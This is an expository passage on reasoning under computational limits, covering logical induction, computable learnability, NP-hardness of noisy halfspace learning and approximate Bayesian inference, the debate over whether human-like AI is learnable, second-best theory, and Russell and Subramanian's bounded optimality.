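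Mercier and colleagues prove that the Gaifman condition is too strong, even if only the theorems of PA have to get probability 1. For example, nobody knows whether some odd number is perfect, that is, equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. For each $n$, a calculation settles whether there is an odd perfect number up to $n$, so PA proves the answer and its probability is 0 or 1. The Gaifman condition requires the probability that any odd perfect number exists to be the limit of these probabilities as $n$ grows. If there is no such number, they are all 0 and so is the limit. If there is one, they are 1 once $n$ reaches it, and the limit is 1. The reasoner is therefore certain of the right answer from the start. Repeating the argument for statements of increasing complexity shows that every true statement gets probability 1 and every false one gets 0. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic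 can define such probabilities, so no machine with an oracle from any finite level can compute them.

Mercier and colleagues then drop the Gaifman condition and replace truth with provability. Every theorem of PA must have probability 1, and if PA proves two statements incompatible, the probability that one or the other holds must be the sum of their probabilities. Some limit-computable probabilities meet these conditions. One can construct them by going through all the statements in order and accepting each one unless PA, together with the statements already accepted, refutes it. Accepted statements get probability 1, their negations get 0, and a weighted average over several such lists gives values in between. The result is limit-computable because determining whether PA will ever refute a statement is like determining whether a program will halt.

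They also prove that nothing better is possible. If a program could compute such probabilities, or even approach them steadily from below or above, we could use it to decide every statement of arithmetic without contradicting PA. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules that out.

This impossibility covers all Turing machines, so it covers finite reasoners too. But its conditions include coherence, which a finite reasoner has no reason to expect of itself. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, point out that PA proves the output of every computation that finishes, so coherent probabilities give that output probability 1. If a program needs a century to print a single digit, someone who hasn't run it would sensibly give each digit a probability of about 10%, but coherent probabilities must give the right digit probability 1 from the start.

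### Prices that improve over time

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for reasoners that are still working out which statements are true, and gave an algorithm that meets it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the standard by comparison with a stock market. Each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement on day $n$ is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Meanwhile, a theorem prover keeps publishing new theorems. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from it over time while risking only a limited amount.

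If a reasoner sells shares in a statement and in its negation for 40 and 50 cents, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of getting $1. A reasoner that kept offering such incoherent prices would lose money without limit, so the sum of the two prices must approach $1. The same argument applies to patterns. If one in ten of a series of slow computations ends in the digit 7, and the share in "this one ends in 7" always costs 5 cents, a trader who buys one each time gains 5 cents on average. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents if the traders can find no better pattern. If a trader can quickly recognize which computations end in 7, the prices must come to reflect that, often long before anyone could finish the computations.

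Some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, so shares in them might never pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how logical induction values these shares. Logical induction considers every way of labeling statements true or false that agrees with the theorems proved so far and with the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". It judges a trader's profit or loss by what the trader's holdings would be worth under each labeling. A program can check this because only the statements in which the trader holds shares matter. Without this method, the price of a share would only estimate whether the statement has a proof.

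The prices on any given day are computable and may be incoherent. They become coherent only in the limit, and the theorem of Mercier and colleagues applies to the limiting prices, so the two results are compatible. Mercier and colleagues write that they are still unsure how to define a computable probability function that learns logically, and suggest a weaker requirement than knowing all theorems. A logical inductor seems a reasonable candidate, although it computes new prices every day instead of one fixed function.

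Logical inductors also avoid the usual paradoxes of self-reference. One example is the statement "The price of this statement today is below 50 cents." If such statements were priced well below 50 cents day after day, they would be true, and traders would profit by buying them. If they were priced well above 50 cents, they would be false, and traders would profit by selling them. The prices therefore have to approach 50 cents, much as a reflective oracle answers "yes" half the time when asked about a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

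Garrabrant and colleagues report that logical inductors strongly trust their own reasoning. This partly answers Arbital's challenge to show how probabilistic reasoning would help with trust in successors. Löb's theorem limits when a reasoner can prove that its own conclusions are true, whereas a logical inductor only assigns high probability to its future prices being good. But the result concerns a reasoner's trust in itself as it continues to think, so trust in a successor with a different design would need a separate argument.

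The guarantee is weak for a reasoner that has to act by a certain day, because a trader may win a million dollars from a logical inductor early on, as long as its winnings eventually stop growing. The calculations also take a lot of computing time. If a trader holds 50 separate statements, a direct check of that one trader may have to consider $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, combinations of true and false.

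## Approximation and tractability: what unlimited learners can do and finite ones cannot

A logical inductor's prices become correct in the limit, but anyone who uses it has to stop on some particular day. Many ideal methods have the same gap between what is proved and what a user gets. The inclusion argument doesn't show that a finite learner can roughly do what an unlimited learner can, because success in a larger class of learners implies nothing about a smaller one. To show that, one needs a program that comes close to what the ideal learner does in a reasonable time, and a task where nearly the right output earns nearly the full score.

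### Four kinds of approximation

Let $a$ be a number that an ideal learner would output, and suppose a program produces estimates $a_1, a_2, a_3, \ldots$ The weakest claim is that the estimates converge to $a$. The predictions of Solomonoff induction can be approximated in this sense. The error could be large at any given stage, and the program can't compute whether it is.

Estimates that only rise toward $a$ are more useful. One example is the number of programs, among the first thousand on some list, that ever halt. Running them all and counting those that have stopped gives a lower bound that improves with time. A count of 412 shows that at least 400 halt, but no count below 500 shows that fewer than 500 halt, however long it has stayed the same.

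A stronger kind comes with a known error at each stage, for example

$$|a_s-a|\le 2^{-s}.$$

A learner can then decide how much accuracy it needs and stop once it reaches that level, but this may take a very long time. The sum $4-\tfrac43+\tfrac45-\tfrac47+\cdots$ approaches $\pi$, and its error is never more than the next term. Guaranteeing an error below $10^{-10}$ with this bound takes about 20 billion terms, and each further decimal place takes ten times as many.

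In the strongest kind, the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of digits. In 1706 John Machin used the formula

$$\pi = 16\arctan\tfrac15-4\arctan\tfrac1{239},$$

which has a similar series for each part. Nine terms bring the error below $10^{-10}$, and about 90 bring it below $10^{-100}$.

| Kind of approximation | Example | What a learner knows when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that settle at an unknown time | Solomonoff's predictions | Nothing about the error |
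| Bounds that improve from one side | Counting programs that have halted | That the true value is at least this large |
| A known error at each stage | The slow series for $\pi$ | The error, which may still be too large |
| A known error in polynomial time | Machin's formula | The error, which it can make small |

A stronger kind of approximation also provides the weaker ones. For example, if estimates have a known error, subtracting it from each estimate and keeping the highest result so far gives rising lower bounds. A finite learner can rely on the strongest kind, and can use the others when it is lucky, as when a one-sided bound happens to answer the question. The rote memorizer of Suzuki and colleagues has a known error but needs more examples than anyone could collect. Its guarantee is like that of the slow series, except that the limit is data instead of time.

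### Classes that no program can learn

In PAC learning, empirical risk minimization gets close to the best rule in any class with finite VC dimension, even if no rule in the class fits the data perfectly. But the theory treats the learner as an arbitrary function, so it doesn't cover whether a program could carry out that method.

In 2020 Sushant Agarwal and colleagues required the learner to be computable and showed that finite VC dimension is then no longer enough for learnability. For example, suppose the items to label are computer programs. For each program that halts, the class contains one rule, which labels that program "yes" and everything else "no". No rule says "yes" to two items, so the VC dimension is 1. Suppose also that the training data consists of program $i$ repeated many times with the label "yes". If program $i$ halts, one rule in the class makes no errors on this data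 and all the others are wrong every time. If it doesn't halt, no rule in the class labels it "yes". A learner that must return a rule from the class would therefore decide whether program $i$ halts, which no Turing machine can do for every $i$.

This obstacle disappears if the learner may return a rule from outside the class. The learner can find the item whose "yes" labels outnumber its "no" labels by the most and return the rule that says "yes" only to that item, without determining whether the program halts.

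But in 2022 Sterkenburg proved that for some classes even this freedom doesn't help. The no-free-lunch theorem gives one way to see why. Suppose a computable learner succeeds with $m$ training examples, meaning that its error is below 1/8 with probability above 6/7 whenever a rule in the class produces the labels. Take any $2m$ items. By the theorem, the learner fails to meet this standard on at least one labelling of them, and a program can find such a labelling by trying all $2^{2m}$. No rule in the class can produce it, because the learner would then have succeeded. So any computable learner for the class can be turned into a program that, given $2m$ items, finds a labelling that no rule in the class produces.

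The remaining step is to build a class for which every such program is wrong. For each program and each group size, the construction reserves a separate block of items and runs the program on it. If the program outputs a labelling as missing, the construction adds a rule to the class with exactly that labelling on the block and "no" everywhere else. At most one rule labels any item in a given block "yes", so the VC dimension is at most 1. A learner with a halting oracle needs only a modest number of examples to learn this class, but no Turing machine can learn it from any number of examples.

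The proof assumes that the learner returns an answer whatever data it gets. If some rule in the class were guaranteed to fit perfectly, a program could try the rules one by one and would eventually find one that agreed with the training data. Label noise has a similar effect on a much more practical task.

### Fitting a line when one label in a hundred is wrong

A *halfspace*, or linear separator, adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A spam filter might give an email 3 points for the word "free", 2 for an unknown sender and −4 if it replies to an earlier message, and reject it if the total exceeds 4. If some halfspace labels every training example correctly, linear programming, a standard method, finds one quickly, as *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) notes.

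Now suppose the best halfspace fits only 99% of the examples. An unlimited learner can try every way of dividing the examples with a halfspace and keep the best. With two features and 1,000 examples, there are at most about a million ways, so an ordinary computer can do this too. With 100 features, there may be $10^{140}$ ways, which is too many for any computer to try.

In 2006 Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved that even when some halfspace fits 99% of the examples, finding one that fits 51% is *NP-hard*, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P equals NP. The same is true if 99% is replaced by any percentage below 100 and 51% by any percentage above 50. Fitting half the examples is trivial, because either "always yes" or "always no" does so. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a halfspace that does noticeably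 better than ignoring the features.

The result still holds under some changes to the task. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves it for data in which 99% of the examples fit an even simpler rule, which outputs "yes" when every feature on a short list has the right value. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) shows that the task stays NP-hard even if the learner can return a curved boundary given by a polynomial of any fixed degree.

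These proofs don't apply to a learner that may return any program. Nobody knows how to derive the difficulty of that more general task from NP-hardness, so the evidence that it is hard comes from other unproved assumptions, including cryptographic ones.

The kind of noise matters even more. In the hard cases, an opponent chooses which labels are wrong and can put all the errors where they mislead most. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos studied *Massart noise*, in which each label flips at random with a probability that may vary from example to example but never exceeds some limit $\eta$ below 1/2. They gave a polynomial-time algorithm whose error comes as close to $\eta$ as desired. With $\eta$ at 1%, it labels almost 99% of examples correctly, whereas an opponent who places 1% of errors can make even 51% accuracy infeasible. Under Massart noise, most copies of any example still have the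 right label, so an opponent can't mislabel a whole region.

Even in friendly conditions, a fast learner may have to pay for its speed with data. Kane, Wang and Zarifis (2023) considered random label noise and features that follow a bell curve. With $d$ features and an allowed excess error of $\epsilon$, about $d/\epsilon$ examples contain enough information. Their fast algorithm needs about

$$\frac{d}{\epsilon}+\frac{d}{\max(p,\epsilon)^2},$$

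where $p$ measures how unevenly the true rule splits the data and is small when one label is rare. For 10,000 features and $p$ and $\epsilon$ both at 0.001, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is ten million examples for an unlimited learner and ten billion for the fast algorithm. Some of this gap may be unavoidable. Kane and colleagues prove that fast algorithms of a common type, those that use only averages over the data, need on the order of $\sqrt d/\max(p,\epsilon)^2$ examples, which here is 100 million.

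### Approximate Bayesian inference

Many models in psychology and engineering describe a reasoner that updates probabilities in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on a few other variables. Calculating exact answers in such networks is NP-hard, so people who use these models often say that the mind or machine approximates the answers.

We can estimate how often a variable in a Bayesian network is true by simulating the network many times and counting. About 18,000 simulations give an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the network is. Estimating a probability given some evidence can take far more. To estimate the probability of a disease given a set of symptoms, this method keeps only the simulated patients who have those symptoms. If one in a million has them, getting 18,000 usable cases takes about 18 billion simulations.

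Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no cleverer method avoids this problem in every network, unless a standard assumption close to $\mathrm P\neq\mathrm{NP}$ is false. Suppose a network tosses 100 fair coins and checks whether the results satisfy some logical formula, and the evidence is that they do. A fast estimator with an error of at most 0.49 could then be used to find a solution to the formula. If it estimates the probability that the first coin landed heads, given this evidence, as at least 0.5, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has heads first. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below 1, so some solution has tails first. Fixing the first coin accordingly and repeating this for the others gives a solution after 100 estimates, if the formula has one. Finding such solutions is NP-hard. If an error of 0.5 were allowed, always answering 0.5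 would suffice.

Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij used such results in 2011 against Bayesian models of thinking. They argued that a modeler can't answer the objection that a model is intractable just by saying that the brain approximates, because the approximation is as intractable as the original task. The brain might still run one of the proposed algorithms, but the modeler then has to say which features of the situations people face make it fast enough.

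Dagum and Luby themselves found one such feature. In 1997 they gave a fast approximation method for networks with no probabilities close to zero, provided the evidence concerns only a few variables. The network with the coins has probabilities of zero, since a formula is certainly true or certainly false once the coins have landed. Whether real networks avoid such probabilities depends on the subject. A medical network, for example, may include a test that never misses a disease.

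MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, considers a reasoner who assigns probabilities to yes-or-no mathematical questions and gets a score for each. He shows that if only the worst score counts, answering 1/2 to every question is optimal unless the reasoner can solve the problem exactly. To compare reasoners, MacFie therefore averages the score over the questions that come up in practice. Under such a standard, a probability can be a good answer to a question whose exact answer is out of reach, as with the digit that takes a century to compute.

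Computational Complexity's *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026) describes machine-learning models in similar terms, as fast programs that output probabilities, with a minimum probability for each outcome. When a cipher is too hard to predict, such a model can avoid false confidence by assigning a probability of 1/2 to each value of every bit.

### The dispute over human-like behavior

A dispute about artificial intelligence also concerns how far a worst-case result extends. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that nobody can feasibly build a human-like system by machine learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as time allows. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method,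 including ones not yet invented.

The engineer has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, that does slightly better than chance. Let $B$ be the set of possible behaviors, $B_s$ the human-like ones in situation $s$, and $n$ the length of a situation's description. The program must satisfy

$$\Pr_s\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\ge\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n),$$

where $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as fast as one over a fixed power of $n$. With two possible behaviors, one of them human-like, and situations of 100 bits, a success rate of 50.01% could be enough. The engineer doesn't even have to find such a program every time, only with a probability that isn't negligible.

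The proof uses a theorem that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 about telling apart two kinds of data source. In the first kind, some short and fast program predicts every label. In the second, no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin. Hirahara proved that it is intractable to determine which kind a given source is. Suppose the engineer had a fast learning method. Someone could run it several times on data from an unknown source and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If one of them did better than chance, the source would be of the first kind, and otherwise of the second. This would be a fast way to do what Hirahara proved intractable, so the fast learning method can't exist. (The length limit is essential here. A method that returned longer programs might beat chance on a source of the second kind, and the test would then give the wrong answer.)

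Van Rooij and colleagues then use the inclusion argument to reason that real engineers must face an even harder task, because they have worse data than Dr. Ingenia and aim much higher than 50.01%. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is a "decoy" that may look human in casual tests but is "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations". They extend this conclusion to single capacities such as language and perception.

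Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the argument uses one symbol for two different things. The engineer's data come from human behavior, but the proof requires the learning method to work for every source that a fast program can sample, including Hirahara's hard ones. Nothing shows that human behavior resembles those hard sources, so a method could learn human behavior and still fail on them.

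The inclusion argument requires the environments to stay the same, and here they don't. The proof requires Dr. Ingenia to succeed on a far larger set of sources than a real engineer faces, which makes the task harder, even though clean data and a low standard make it easier. The theorem therefore gives no lower bound for the real engineer's task.

To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behavior" in it with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logical formula hard to solve because solving formulas is hard in general,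 but a fast method exists if each condition in the formula involves only two variables.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim that learning human behavior is tractable, and he considers how someone might repair the proof. They could describe human behavior mathematically and show that learning it is hard, but nobody has such a description. They could also look for some part of human behavior that is hard to learn. People with pen and paper can carry out complicated algorithms, perhaps including some that scramble their input beyond recognition. But the steps they write down may make the algorithm easy to learn, and code for it may already be in the training data. Predicting what someone writes with a secret one-time pad is impossible, but a system that can't do this is no less human-like.

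Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the theorem's use, though not against the theorem itself. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that the proof shows that some sources are easy to sample and hard to learn, given standard assumptions. Leslie Valiant made the same point about functions in 1984. We then need experiments to tell how closely particular systems match human behavior, and van Rooij and colleagues do cite some in which an apparent likeness disappeared under stricter tests.

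They also argue, without relying on the theorem, that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable should be able to show that a feasible procedure for achieving it exists. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. The demand is reasonable if "inevitable" means certain, but a forecast can be well supported without a proof.

Guerzhoy's objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the claimed proof. In a later article, van Rooij and Guest still call AI systems decoys and say that they "cannot scale". Guerzhoy's paper also argues from evolution. The Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with language, so if no physical process can feasibly do that unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something extraordinarily improbable happened here. This argument is less convincing than his first objection, because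 intractability concerns how the time needed grows with problem size, and one planet with one such species provides no information about that growth. Evolution also had no examples of human behavior to learn from, so it wasn't doing Dr. Ingenia's task.

### When closer is not better

A finite learner that moves closer to an ideal may perform worse. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general version of this for economics, which they called the theory of the *second best*. If an economy can't meet one of the conditions for an optimum, meeting more of the others doesn't necessarily improve it.

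Suppose one company makes a chemical. The first unit is worth nearly $100 to its buyer, and each further unit is worth a dollar less than the one before. Each unit costs $20 to make and causes $40 of pollution damage, which nobody pays for. The best output is 40 units, because any further unit is worth less than the $60 it costs society. A monopolist who ignores the pollution maximizes profit by selling exactly 40 units at $60 each, and the total benefit to society is about $800. If the government introduces competition, which a perfect market would have, the price falls to $20 and output rises to 80 units. The additional 40 units cost society about $800 more than they are worth, which cancels the whole benefit.

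The monopoly and the unpriced pollution were two departures from the ideal that offset each other. A learner's faults can do the same. If it treats related pieces of evidence as independent, it will be overconfident, but a habit of updating too little may roughly correct for that. Correcting only the under-updating would then make its predictions worse. Osherson, Stob and Weinstein's theorem about mechanical Bayesians is a more extreme case.

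Philosophers have asked whether coherence, the requirement that beliefs obey the rules of probability, is an ideal of this kind. In a 2018 article, Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel defended approximate coherence, provided that the reasoner approaches it in the right way. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. As with incoherent share prices, a trader can exploit this for a certain profit of 20 cents on a pair of $1 bets. We can score the forecaster's accuracy by adding the squared differences between the forecasts and the truth, so a lower score is better.

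| Belief in rain | Belief in no rain | Certain loss | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 20 cents | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 10 cents | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | none | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 5 cents | 0.013 | 1.713 |

Lowering both beliefs equally moves them straight toward the nearest coherent pair. At each step the certain loss shrinks and the score improves, whatever the weather. The beliefs in the last row are also closer to coherence than the original ones, but the forecaster is much less accurate if the day stays dry.

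The straight path to coherence is easy to find with two beliefs, but it may be hard to find with many logically related ones. Someone who is certain of each of a thousand conditions is coherent only if all of them can be true together, and checking this is NP-hard in general. A finite reasoner may therefore benefit from moving toward coherence in the right direction but have no feasible way to find that direction.

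### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* proposes giving up the unlimited ideal as a target. Perfect rationality means taking the best action at every moment given the information so far, which is impossible because thinking takes time. An agent with what they call calculative rationality eventually finds the action that was best when it began to think. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

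A third option is to choose how much to calculate, weighing the benefit of each calculation against the time it takes. Making that choice also takes calculation, and Russell and Subramanian note that this choice is often harder than the original decision.

Their alternative, *bounded optimality*, applies to programs instead of actions. For a machine $M$ and an environment $E$, let $\mathcal L_M$ be the set of programs that the machine can run and $V(l,M,E)$ the value of what happens when it runs program $l$. A program $l^*$ is bounded-optimal if

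$$V(l^*,M,E)=\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}V(l,M,E).$$

A machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them is best. A standard that requires only the best of these programs can therefore always be met, whereas perfect rationality can require something that no program can do.

One of their applications is a machine that sorts mail. Suppose one letter passes its camera every second. An accurate program takes three seconds to read an address and is right 99.9% of the time, while a quick one takes 0.8 seconds and is right 95% of the time. Of 300 letters, the quick program sorts about 285 correctly, but the accurate one has time to read only 100. The accurate program is therefore worse on this machine, though it would be better on one four times as fast, where it could read every letter.

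Russell and Subramanian count cooperation between finite automata in the repeated prisoner's dilemma as an early result about bounded optimality, in which memory is limited instead of time. They also suspect that programs designed to be right eventually are a poor starting point for programs that have to be right soon.

MacFie reaches a similar position on mathematical uncertainty. With unlimited computation, there would be no need to weigh quality against the computation used. Because computation is limited, he argues, an uncomputable prior like Solomonoff's can't be the right compromise. He suggests fixing a limit, such as polynomial time, and looking for the best method within it. He admits that this assumes an analyst who can compare all the methods, which may take far more computing power than any of them uses. The designer of a mail sorter can do that work once, before the machine is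 switched on, but a learner that has to find its own best program while it runs can't.

Because exact optima are hard to find, Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program is *asymptotically* bounded-optimal if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently large problems as the best program does on the original machine. Under this standard, a program can handle an unknown deadline by running for one second, then starting again with two, then four, and so on, and keeping the latest finished answer. If the deadline comes after 100 seconds, it has finished the 32-second attempt. On a machine four times as fast, it would have finished an attempt worth 128 of the original seconds, more than the 100 available to a program designed for that deadline on the original machine. A factor of four is modest, but the definition allows any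 constant, so a program that needed a machine a billion times faster could also qualify.
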